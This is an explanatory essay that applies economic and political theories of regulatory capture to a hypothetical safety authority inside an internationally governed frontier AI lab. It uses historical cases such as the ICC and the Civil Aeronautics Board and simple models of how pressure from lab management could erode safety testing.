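# Regulatory capture theory, its critics, and the safety authority inside an international AI lab

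## What a safety authority inside an international AI lab would be, and what capture means

Regulatory capture happens when a supervisor that exists to protect the public comes to serve the people it supervises, or some other special interest. Economists, political scientists and lawyers developed the idea by studying national agencies that oversee whole industries, such as railways, airlines and banks. It has been applied less to organisations that supervise themselves. Several writers on AI governance now want governments to build the most advanced AI together in one laboratory, which would need a safety authority with the power to refuse it permission to proceed. If that authority works in the same building and on the same payroll as the laboratory, some of the older theories of capture may apply more strongly, and others hardly at all.

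### Labs on paper

An international AI lab would be an organisation that several governments jointly fund and govern, and that trains frontier AI systems, the largest and most capable of their day. No such lab exists. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, points out that the label covers many designs, which differ in how far the project absorbs private industry and how it sells what it makes, and could have very different results. Proposals also differ on who the members would be. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have the US build the lab with its allies and with companies. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the US and its rival China to back a lab together.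 *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes the case to mid-sized economies, which have far less computing capacity than the US. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the US had capacity equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the US.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a very restrictive international lab. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most or all mental work.) One highly secure facility would have the sole right to train AI above some threshold of computing power, and the signatory governments would forbid such training everywhere else. The lab would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and move slowly to more capable models once it had proved the earlier ones safe. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and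 wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues let the lab itself judge whether its models are safe. They mention a monitoring agency once and give it no power to refuse anything.

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare a shared facility with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project" in *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, for operating rules and decision procedures. An earlier CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), places a joint lab within a wider framework that sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Only the joint lab may build systems in the third tier, which are too dangerous for companies to build but still tolerable. A political council must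 first authorise the work on the recommendation of a separate agency, so the expert check is outside the lab.

William MacAskill's plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Governments would buy equity in the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but they are useful here because they show where the money and the votes would go.

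| Proposal | Who pays | Who votes | Who profits | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Member states, by no stated formula | No voting rule | All signatories, "equitably" | The lab itself |
| CIGI's joint lab, in the 2024 design (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | No funder in the list of institutions | A political council, by no stated formula | The world at large, in principle | The council, or the agency by withholding its recommendation |
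| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Governments, companies and individuals who buy equity | Governments only, in proportion to equity | Investors in proportion to their stake, plus a share for co-operative non-members | A majority of votes, which the US holds alone; leaders of founding members, through kill switches |

The American share in the last row comes from MacAskill's division of the equity: 52 per cent for the US, 15 per cent for the other founding members between them, 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing, and 23 per cent left for later buyers. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could settle them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and choosing the contractor, need two-thirds of the votes. Starting a training run does not count as a major decision.

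The US might be able to meet even the two-thirds requirement for a major decision by itself. Equity held by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the count covered only voting shares, the US would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. In the main text, MacAskill prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves that condition out.

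The draft defines safety in its preamble but provides very few mechanisms to ensure it. Development "will follow a responsible scaling policy", which a supermajority of votes must approve. Several AI companies have written such policies for themselves, tying each level of capability to the safeguards a developer must have in place before going further. MacAskill names nobody to run the tests, decide whether the results are good enough, or refuse consent when they are not. The draft's one expert committee would only rule, if necessary, on whether AGI has arrived. The governments with the largest stakes would write the policy, judge whether the project had kept to it, and collect the largest profits from going ahead. The kill switches don't fill this gap, because MacAskill wants them as a guard against the US seizing the data centres, and a prime minister with a switch would know only as much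 about a training run as the people who brief them.

### A supervisor on the payroll

A safety authority is a unit inside the lab that reviews the lab's work for danger and can withhold consent to a training run or a release.

The closest thing to a blueprint for such an authority is a proposal for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse large training runs. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, at each of several checkpoints: before training starts, after its main phase, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gains access to any further system.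 A supermajority of the board would have to accept each safety case. Internal auditors would check that the teams followed the safety rules, and a separate team would work solely on estimating the probability of catastrophe.

That last team is there because of an old dispute over whether the people who measure a risk should be separate from those who manage it. In 1983 the US National Research Council, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals, warned that blurring the line between the two tasks can distort the measurement. But it did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might then communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AGI development justify the separation. An authority inside a lab is a compromise, since it keeps the two groups separate but close enough to consult each other in person.

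The *example lab* is an invented case that illustrates the arrangement. Ten member states fund it and have votes on its governing council. A director and senior staff, together called the management, run the research and answer for its results. A safety authority of 40 people reviews the work, and no large training run may start without its consent.

Unlike a national regulator's inspectors, who supervise a separate company, those 40 reviewers have the same employer as the researchers they review, so a refusal embarrasses the organisation that issues their contracts. Their salaries come out of the same budget as the computing time they may forbid the lab to use. They share a building with the researchers and eat lunch with people whose year of work they may have to halt. They read test results on systems that the lab's engineers maintain, and see only what those systems record and what management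 lets them open. A good reviewer who wants to rise beyond a unit of 40 will probably look to the research divisions, and some reviewers will have come from there.

Supervisors inside a lab may hear of a worrying result the same day, while an outside regulator has to wait for the company to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that an AI system could become dangerous during training, well before release, and that the technical staff would be the first to know. That is one reason to want supervisors on site. Some AI companies now host resident evaluators from outside organisations.

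The example lab also differs from the national case in who oversees the regulator. A national regulator and the company it regulates both answer to a legislature and courts, which as a rule own no shares in the company. In the lab, the authority and management both answer to the council, whose members pay for the lab and hope to gain from it. The authority could therefore be captured by management, which may want its runs approved, or by a member state, which may want them approved sooner, later, or on terms that suit its own industry.

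### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a regulated industry repeatedly and deliberately turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They use "industry" as shorthand, since a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulator. In a lab, by the same definition, a special interest captures a supervisor when it repeatedly and deliberately steers the supervisor's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own.

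This definition excludes several things that can look like capture. Suppose the authority at the example lab consents to a run that the director badly wanted, and the model turns out to be dangerous. If the director paid a reviewer to sign, that was bribery. A bribe can affect a single decision, whereas capture requires a pattern and can happen without anyone breaking a law. If the reviewers relied on a test that could not have detected the danger, they were incompetent or unlucky, but nobody steered them. They may also have read the evidence carefully and honestly agreed with the director. An authority that approves 19 runs out of 20 may have reviewed 19 safe runs. If the reviewers gradually picked up the researchers' way of thinking through everyday contact, without anyone intending it, Carpenter and Moss would not count that as capture either, however poor the decisions became. They hold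 that a benefit to the supervised party is weak evidence of capture and that a motive is not much stronger, and they turn the definition into a three-part test of evidence. They admit that so strict a test will miss some real cases.

"The public interest" is the difficult phrase. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure it, by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by the calculations of welfare economics, but don't pick one. They ask only that anyone who alleges capture first state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. For a national agency, the legislature is at least a plausible source of such a view. The council of an international lab is a worse source, because its ten governments represent only their own populations and a dangerous model could also harm people in countries without a seat.

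Suppose the council votes openly and under its own rules to lower the bar for consent. Carpenter and Moss think such loosening is less likely to be capture when voters have approved it through repeated elections than when an agency does it unprompted. That defence only partly covers the council's vote, because most of the people at risk never had a say. If a member state telephones the head of the authority before every decision, that is much easier to classify as capture.

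Capture can serve two aims. *Entry-barrier capture* produces rules that protect established producers from rivals. Mid-twentieth-century writers on capture worried mainly about this kind. Carpenter and Moss think the best-documented American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which critics accused of running air travel as a cartel, but they find the proof incomplete even there. *Corrosive capture*, their term, weakens rules or enforcement to reduce the supervised party's costs. They point to federal agencies overriding stricter state rules as a plausible recent pattern. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two banking regulators ruled that states could not apply their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. Either kind of capture can be weak, so that supervision is still worth having, or strong enough that the public would be better off without it.

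Corrosion is the obvious danger in a lab. The authority might drop a test because it takes three weeks, or raise the threshold at which a training run counts as large. But a captured authority could also be too strict, creating entry barriers beyond the treaty restrictions on rival training in both MAGIC and the Forethought plan. MacAskill would let members train their own large models if the project approved. If the lab's safety authority advised on those applications, it could protect the lab's monopoly by finding every one of them unsafe. A government whose own companies had fallen behind might also press for delays for reasons unrelated to danger.

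Four theories try to explain how a supervisor gets into this position. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Later economists, among them Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, modelled several interest groups competing for the regulator's favour, with the outcome depending on the balance between them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled collusion, in which a supervisor knows something its superiors do not and the supervised party rewards it for staying silent. The legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, also known as cognitive capture, in which supervisors come to see problems as the supervised do, without any bargain. The sceptics, Carpenter and Moss among them, accept that capture is real but think observers diagnose it far too often, on evidence that would fit honest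 regulation just as well.

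## Stigler's claim that industries acquire their regulators

Stigler's theory, the first of those, grew out of a long argument about American railroads. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railroads overcharged them and favoured some customers over others. Five years later a railroad president, Charles Perkins, asked the lawyer Richard Olney to help get rid of it. Olney, who soon afterwards became US Attorney General, advised against it. He wrote that an attack would probably fail, and that if the railroads called the commission useless, Congress might give it real power. He added that the courts had already weakened the commission so much that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet its existence satisfied the public, and that as it aged, it would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The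 New York Review of Books printed much of his reply in a 1973 essay on regulation.

For a quarter of a century that forecast looked wrong. Farmers and shippers, backed by Theodore Roosevelt, won a law in 1906 that let the commission cap railroad rates, and its power and prestige peaked in the following decade. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus means wasting away), dated the commission's decline to the end of the First World War. He argued that an agency stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. By 1920 the commission had stopped the worst abuses, so shippers had less reason to keep lobbying for it. Farmers were losing influence as people moved to the cities, and the railroads had decided that they could accept regulation. The commission needed new supporters and found them in railroad management.

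The commission and the railroads both benefited from their friendship for a while. In 1932 the commissioners wrote that hardly anyone wanted controls on truck charges for the sake of shippers. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges for their competitors. The commission endorsed truck regulation that year, and Congress passed it in 1935. In 1950 railroad witnesses dominated the Senate hearings on a plan to put the commission's administration under a chairman appointed by the president. The Senate blocked the plan by 66 votes to 13 but let nearly identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission go through. Huntington saw no point in protecting the independence of an agency that was no longer impartial, and recommended moving its work into the Commerce Department.

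Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) generalized the railroad story into a life cycle in which commissions start out vigorous and end up protecting the industries they regulate. The historian William Novak disputes the history behind both accounts. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he holds that the commissions' founders worried about corporate influence from the beginning.

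Huntington and Bernstein described sound institutions going bad with age, but George Stigler thought that most of them had worked as intended from the start. In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered consumers' bills, and found none. According to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues), this left him wondering why such regulation existed and why it lasted. He answered in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

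### What a government can sell, and what it charges

Unlike companies, governments can lawfully force people to do things, and Stigler listed four favours that an industry might want from that power. The most obvious is a cash subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion that US airlines had received as "air mail" payments by 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail. An industry may also want the government to keep new competitors out. It may want rules that hold back substitutes for its product or promote things that people buy alongside it. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry may want the government to fix prices, because companies that agree on a price among themselves are always tempted to undercut it.

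Stigler argued that industries usually prefer having their rivals kept out to receiving cash, because anyone who enters a subsidised industry can claim a share of the subsidy. The US government at the time limited oil imports by quota, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. By Stigler's figures, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one.

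In return for these favours, politicians expect votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that so many legislators were lawyers because a company can reward a lawyer by hiring the legislator's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a doctor. If a legislator refuses ten large industries, all ten will back a more obliging candidate at the next election.

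The public could in principle outvote all ten. Stigler's explanation for why it doesn't draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The oil quotas cost each of roughly 200 million Americans about $25 a year. Finding out about the quotas and organising against them would have cost any one person far more. Everyone would also have gained from a successful campaign whether or not they had helped, so each had a reason to leave the work to others, which Olson called free riding. Refiners faced the same temptation, but there were few of them and each had a great deal at stake, so they could more easily agree to share the cost of lobbying. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and that it was only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries would put more into lobbying.

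### Trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads, mostly on short journeys. If interest groups had shaped the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where the railroads' average haul was long, since trucks threatened those railroads less. Good roads should also have meant higher limits, because heavy trucks would do them less damage. Stigler fitted an equation of this form across the states:

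W = a + bF + cH + dR

W is a state's weight limit, F the number of trucks per thousand people in farming, H the average length of a railroad haul, and R the share of highways with a high-grade surface. Stigler estimated a, b, c and d separately for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks, and reported that b, c and d were statistically significant and had the predicted sign.

The other test asked when each state first licensed various occupations, such as barbers and veterinarians. A licence keeps competitors out, so an occupation should get one earlier where it has more votes and its members can organise more easily. Stigler measured votes by the occupation's share of the state's workforce, and ease of organising by the fraction of its members living in large cities. Nine coefficients were significant, all with the expected sign, but more than half were not, and many of those had the wrong sign.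 When Stigler pooled the occupations, city living had a clear effect. By that estimate, an occupation wholly in large cities would be licensed about twelve years before one wholly outside them. Share of the workforce had no clear effect (t = 0.59, where the usual threshold is about 2). Stigler partly blamed the data. The figures for barbers, for instance, came from 1930, although 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910.

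Neither test can distinguish capture from sensible regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer other explanations for both results. A thinly populated state would have long railroad hauls, and it could also allow heavier trucks because fewer people would be in their way. States may have licensed an occupation first where it had the most practitioners and customers, because checking quality would do the most good there.

 

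The truck weight limits that Stigler mentions in passing are stronger evidence than either regression. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad, even though the number of stations makes no difference to how much a truck damages the road.

Stigler reasoned similarly about the oil quotas. Their official purpose was to secure a domestic supply of oil in case of war. Stigler argued that a tariff would have done this more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from shutting out foreign oil, and concluded that the choice of quotas showed whom the policy was for. Here Stigler relies on an unstated general rule, inferring a policy's purpose from its effects and ignoring its stated aims. Sceptics reject that inference. Stigler based it on the assumption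 that people use political systems rationally to get what they want. Stigler thought criticising the railroad commission for favouring railroads made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. Anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers.

### How much of "as a rule" survives

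Carrigan and Coglianese think "as a rule" exaggerates the power of business. Companies often fight costly regulation and lose, as many did over the environmental and consumer laws of Stigler's day. Within about a decade of the article, the US had also deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing barriers that industries would defend under Stigler's theory. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler barely distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them, though the two answer to different people. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already called the economists' version of capture the most promising but found significant weaknesses in its theory and evidence.

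Sam Peltzman, who with Gary Becker later extended the theory to competing interest groups, concedes much of this in an essay for Lancieri and colleagues' collection. The essay accepts that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends. Its example comes from Peltzman's time on the White House economic staff. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican minority leader in the House, blocked a plan to deregulate freight because truckers and their union had frightened too many members of Congress. Four years later Ford, by then president, revived the idea, and within five years all of it was law. Inflation and the cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads had made the old system too expensive to keep.

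Peltzman keeps a claim about the years in between. Once a regulator exists, the industry will always be there, informed and organised, and any other group that wants to be heard must organise too. Carrigan and Coglianese keep a similar claim and treat influence as a matter of degree. This narrower claim is the one worth testing on a lab, because governments would create the safety authority for their own reasons and the question is what happens to it afterwards.

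### The argument inside the example lab

The safety authority at the example lab can offer approvals, delays and exemptions, which can be worth a great deal even though it sets no prices and hands out no money. Suppose the lab spends $10 million a day on computing. A safety test that leaves the machines idle for three weeks costs $210 million, and a reviewer who waives it has in effect granted a subsidy of that size. Unlike the refiners, management has no reason to prefer an indirect favour, because no newcomer can claim a share.

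Olson's argument applies especially strongly to the side that gains. The lab has a single management, so it avoids the free-rider problem an industry faces when it asks its members to pay for lobbying. The ten member states are also few enough to organise. A dangerous model would put everyone else in the world at risk, and most of them will never hear that the authority waived a test.

The argument is less secure when applied to the people who lose from regulatory capture. Stigler's voters ignore the oil quotas because each loses so little, but a person whom an AI system might kill has a lot to lose. Such people may well pay attention, especially after an accident, though they would still be tempted to leave the campaigning to others.

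Management would also be exposed to the danger. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein argued that in health and safety regulation, the agency's view of the public interest and the company's business interest tend to converge, because no company wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor. That should make a lab's director easier to supervise than a railroad's, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If a run carries a small chance of disaster, the director shares the risk with everybody but takes far more than an equal share of the credit if it succeeds. Bernstein also warned that when a technology is new and changing fast, regulating it and promoting it can become indistinguishable.

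Management would also have to offer something other than votes in exchange for favorable treatment, since it has none to deliver and the authority's reviewers don't run for election. It could offer the council early results, prestige and work for national companies, and council members could then press the authority through its budget. This is the route Stigler described, with the council in place of the legislature. Management could also go straight to the reviewers, but Stigler says little about officials as distinct from politicians, so his theory doesn't help predict which route would matter more.

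Huntington's older account may better explain how the lab's authority could lose its supporters. The railroad commission lost its first supporters partly because it had succeeded. An authority that prevents accidents for ten years will give governments little reason to keep defending its budget, while management will still have contact with it every day. Olney's advice would also suit a director who feared outside regulation, because a weak authority inside the lab could reassure the public that no other supervisor was needed.

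### If the lab had a monopoly

In the ordinary case, the example lab's safety authority reviews only the lab's own work, so it cannot keep rivals out. It could do so if governments gave the lab the sole right to train frontier models, as the MAGIC proposal would, and made the authority's rulings binding on outsiders.

| Favour in Stigler's list | Authority that reviews only its own lab | Authority that also binds outsiders |
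|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Waived tests that save computing time | The same |
| Control of entry | None | Refusing outsiders permission to train |
| Control of substitutes | None | Stricter limits on smaller models that customers could use instead |
| Price fixing | None | No power over prices, but a lab without rivals can charge more |

The Civil Aeronautics Board had comparable power over entry. The historian Thomas McCraw wrote that sixteen airlines flew the main routes in 1938 and that the board never admitted another (quoted on the Technology Liberation Front blog, 2010). It often ruled that no applicant met the test of "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Outsiders would struggle to challenge an AI safety authority that did the same, because they could not see its evidence. Reviewers need not be corrupt for this to happen. Alfred Kahn, the economist who later chaired the board,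 observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for a service comes to identify the public interest with the companies that already provide it. If the lab were a monopoly, it would be the only such company.

The New York Review essay that printed Olney's letter argued that an agency that only polices hazards or fraud will usually do no more harm than good, even when political pressure has neutralised it, whereas one that controls entry and prices can give an industry more power than it would have without regulation. By that reasoning, giving the authority jurisdiction over outsiders makes its capture more harmful to everyone except the lab. The comparison is imperfect because a neutralised authority at a frontier lab might let through a catastrophe, which few captured agencies of the 1970s could have done.

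Stigler's rule would be a poor guide to whether such an authority had been captured. MAGIC's declared purpose is to keep rivals from training large models, so the lab would gain just as much from refusing a rival's run honestly as corruptly. The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana suggest a better check. If the authority refused an outsider's run but approved one of the lab's own with the same computing power, safeguards and test results, danger could not explain the difference.

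## Competing interest groups and rival sponsors

Stigler's successors agreed that regulators respond to organised pressure, but dropped the idea that one group wins everything. Sam Peltzman described Stigler's theory as an auction in which the highest bidder gains the right to tax everyone else. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman argued that a regulator who wants to stay in office would never give one group everything, because the losers have some political weight too. Stigler reached the same view at about the same time.

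### The price a regulator would choose

In Peltzman's model, a regulator sets the price of an industry's product and wants as large a political majority as possible, since a larger one makes the job safer and wins more deference from budget committees. The majority M depends on the price p and the industry's profit π:

M = M(p, π)

Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and producers give more as their profit rises. Profit rises with the price up to the monopoly price, which a perfectly organised cartel would charge, and falls beyond that because too many customers stop buying.

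If the regulator raises the price slightly, some consumers turn hostile and some producers become more grateful. At the best price for the regulator, the two effects cancel out:

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

The first term is negative, so the second must be positive. Producers reward profit, which makes ∂M/∂π positive, so dπ/dp must be positive as well. Profit would therefore still rise if the regulator raised the price slightly, which means the chosen price is below the monopoly price. Near the top of the profit curve, a small price cut barely reduces the industry's profit but still pleases consumers, so a regulator who needs their support will make it. Producers would get the monopoly price only if consumers put up no resistance. Peltzman concluded that even a perfectly organised cartel would get less from the government than it could by fixing prices privately.

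The equation doesn't determine how far below the monopoly level the regulator will set the price. Peltzman took the groups' relative power as given, much as economists do with consumers' tastes, and asked what happens when circumstances change. He predicted that if an industry's costs rose, the regulator would let prices rise enough for consumers to share the loss. He also predicted that the regulator would spread favours among customers, so that those who are cheap to serve subsidise those who are expensive.

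Peltzman checked the last prediction against air fares on 29 American routes in 1968. Long flights cost less per mile. An airline free to maximise profit would raise its markup with distance up to about 600 miles, where cars and trains stop being serious competition, then hold it steady. A regulator using long flights to subsidise short ones would let the markup keep rising. The 1968 markup rose at the same rate on both sides of 600 miles. By 1974 this pattern had disappeared because the Civil Aeronautics Board had begun to base fares on costs, a change Peltzman did not claim the model could explain. The paper contains almost no other tests.

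### Weeks of testing

The same balancing can take place in the example lab. Suppose the head of the safety authority wants to keep the post and needs support both from people who fear an accident and from management. Requiring t weeks of testing before a training run earns 12√t units of support from the fearful. The square root means that each extra week reassures them less than the one before: the first is worth 12 units and the ninth about 2. Every week also costs 2 units of support from management, because the computers stand idle at $10 million a day. Total support is

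S(t) = 12√t − 2t

The slope of support is 6/√t − 2, which is zero when √t = 3, so the head of the authority would ask for nine weeks of testing. If management becomes influential enough for its opposition to count double, support becomes 12√t − 4t, which has zero slope when √t = 1.5, and the requirement falls to 2.25 weeks. This removes three-quarters of the testing, but not all of it, and cuts management's bill for idle machines from $630 million to about $158 million.

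Peltzman's result holds here partly because the square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first few hours of testing always gain more support than they lose. In Peltzman's model the industry loses almost nothing by its first concession, but a director who wants no tests loses $10 million on the first day of testing, as on every later day. If support for testing rose more gently at the start, a powerful enough management could abolish testing. The result depends less on the formula if the director wants some testing anyway, to avoid releasing a model that embarrasses the lab, because the first day beyond that amount would then cost management little.

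Partial capture can also do more damage in a lab than in an airline market. Passengers save money whenever a fare is below the monopoly price, even if it could be lower still. But if a danger appears only late in the third week of testing, stopping after 2.25 weeks will miss it. The authority's approval may reassure governments that would otherwise have asked more questions, in which case the public could be worse off than with no authority.

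Nine weeks isn't necessarily the right amount either, since the formula measures support rather than safety. The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, gives an example of excessive caution. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration paused a Covid-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clots in seven million doses. Shleifer blames incentives rather than capture, because the agency suffers if a vaccine kills a few people but not if a delay leaves thousands more infected.

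### Waste as a brake

In Becker (1983), *A Theory Of Competition Among Pressure Groups For Political Influence*, groups spend effort on political pressure. The result depends on how good each group is at applying pressure, how many members it has, and the deadweight cost of the favour in question, meaning a loss to some people that is nobody else's gain. The model does not include a regulator with career interests.

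Suppose a subsidy gives farmers $100 and costs taxpayers $150. Taxpayers have more reason to resist it than if they were losing only $100. As the gap between the two amounts (the deadweight cost) grows, taxpayers push harder and farmers push less, so the subsidy shrinks. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities* (2008) quotes Becker's proposition: "An increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy." Becker thought the same competition could explain why governments correct market failures as well as why they favour the powerful. If a policy produces more than it costs, its supporters stand to gain more than its opponents stand to lose.

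In the example lab, waiving three weeks of tests saves $210 million. If skipping them adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million, and the waiver may be sensible. If the added chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, nearly five times what management saves. By Becker's reasoning, the waiver should then meet much stronger opposition.

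That opposition depends on people knowing the odds, and the only ones able to estimate them may work for management or the authority. Even those who knew would face the free-rider problem that Olson described. Becker's argument has some support in the case of taxes. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, compared many countries between 1973 and 1990 and found larger governments where taxes were broad and fairly flat. The explanation they favour is that taxpayers resist such taxes less because they waste less. But nobody outside the lab would be notified that their risk had gone up, as taxpayers are notified of what they owe.

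Waste doesn't always weaken a favoured group, either. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that farmers may prefer price supports to a more efficient transfer because the supports keep people in farming, which preserves farmers' political power. A lab's management might similarly want sites in many member countries, even if one site would be cheaper, because each site would give another government jobs to protect.

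### Who notices the costs

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a simpler guide to when the losers will fight back. He asked whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many, and asked the same about its benefits. The lab decisions in the table are illustrations.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight. *Which country's company wins the contract to build the models* | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the many against an organised few. *Requiring a three-week safety test* |
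| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the few win a favour that hardly anyone opposes. *Waiving the test* | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides. *Whether to pay for the lab out of taxes* |

Imposing a test and waiving it fall into different categories in Wilson's scheme, although the same people gain or lose in both cases. An accident or a public campaign may persuade governments to create a strict authority. Ralph Nader, whose attacks on the car industry in the 1960s helped to bring in federal safety standards, is the usual example of an entrepreneur in Wilson's sense. But nobody can run a national campaign over every waiver. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who also contributed to the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, describes a similar sequence in American law, in which a notorious problem produces major new rules and industry weakens them once public attention has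 moved on. If the authority had to publish each waiver, with a reason, campaigners would at least know when to object.

### Sunstein's doubts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks explanations of this kind leave out regulators' main reason for acting, which is their belief that a rule will do good. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, and had some involvement in thousands of them. In the same collection, Sunstein calls Stigler's claim about industries acquiring regulation false, and lists seven rules that it doesn't fit. One, from 2014, required rear-view cameras in new cars. It was expected to cost more than $600 million a year, and car companies strongly opposed it. Another raised the compensation that airlines owe passengers they bump from overbooked flights. According to Sunstein, officials adopted these rules because they judged the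 benefits to exceed the costs.

Sunstein also objects to the word "acquired". Nobody literally buys a regulation, he argues, so anyone who says an industry acquired one should name the threat or promise that made the agency issue it. He accepts that such cases exist, but says companies more often use threats and promises to stop rules than to obtain them. He thinks researchers should instead study how regulators' beliefs are shaped by whom they hear from and what they would like to be true.

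Sunstein is defending decisions he took part in, and he selected the rules on his list. Daniel Carpenter agrees with him that Stigler's theory doesn't fit many regulations, but thinks Stigler mostly had in mind whole systems of restrictions on newcomers, not single rules like those on the list. Carpenter adds that Stigler might have answered that a few counterexamples don't rule out strong examples elsewhere, such as the licensing of barbers. Epstein points out that industry often loses to other organised groups. He thinks disability campaigners now organise easily enough to win rules like the first on Sunstein's list, which made courtrooms, swimming pools and golf courses more accessible. A rule that an industry resists can also help its largest firms. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman later observed that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove out many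 smaller banks.

The best answer to Sunstein is in Peltzman's original model. A regulator who balances several groups will often impose rules that the industry hates, so Sunstein's list counts against Stigler's idea of a single winner but not against partial capture. The director of the example lab would complain whether testing took 2.25 weeks or nine. Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales propose a "screaming test": any rule that really protects consumers must hurt the industry a bit, so an industry that doesn't complain has probably escaped the rule or benefited from it. The test is less useful when the industry does complain. Silence from the director would be a bad sign, but complaints would only show that the tests burden the lab.

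The drawback of Peltzman's answer is that complaints now fit an honest regulator and a partly captured one equally well. A better check is why the authority changes its requirements. An honest authority might shorten its tests if new evidence showed less danger or computing time became more expensive, but it should not do so because an ally of the director has become chair of the council. If the authority shortens its tests after a change like that, with the costs and the evidence unchanged, Peltzman's explanation fits better than Sunstein's.

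### Ten sponsors and one authority

The authority would also have to satisfy ten governments at once. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) studied the general problem of one agent whose choices affect several principals, the people or organisations trying to influence it. A brand manager who reports to both the marketing and the finance vice-president is in this position. Each principal separately announces how much it will pay for each possible outcome. The principals can observe the outcome but not the agent's actions, and the agent responds to the sum of their offers.

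Because only the sum matters, any principal can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with its own. The offers settle only when no principal would gain by changing the total. Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals then jointly pay the least that would get the agent to act as it does, though the agent may still do something that suits them badly. If principals would lose from hidden conduct even when acting together, they generally lose more when acting separately. The lab probably fits this case, because governments could see whether the authority approved a run but not how carefully it had read the evidence.

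The model covers sponsors with a recognised power to reward or penalise, such as governments that control parts of a budget. It leaves out bribes and campaign contributions, because people who offer them have to bargain with the agent. It also measures efficiency only for the parties to the arrangement, so if ten governments induced a hasty review, the result could count as efficient even if it harmed everyone else.

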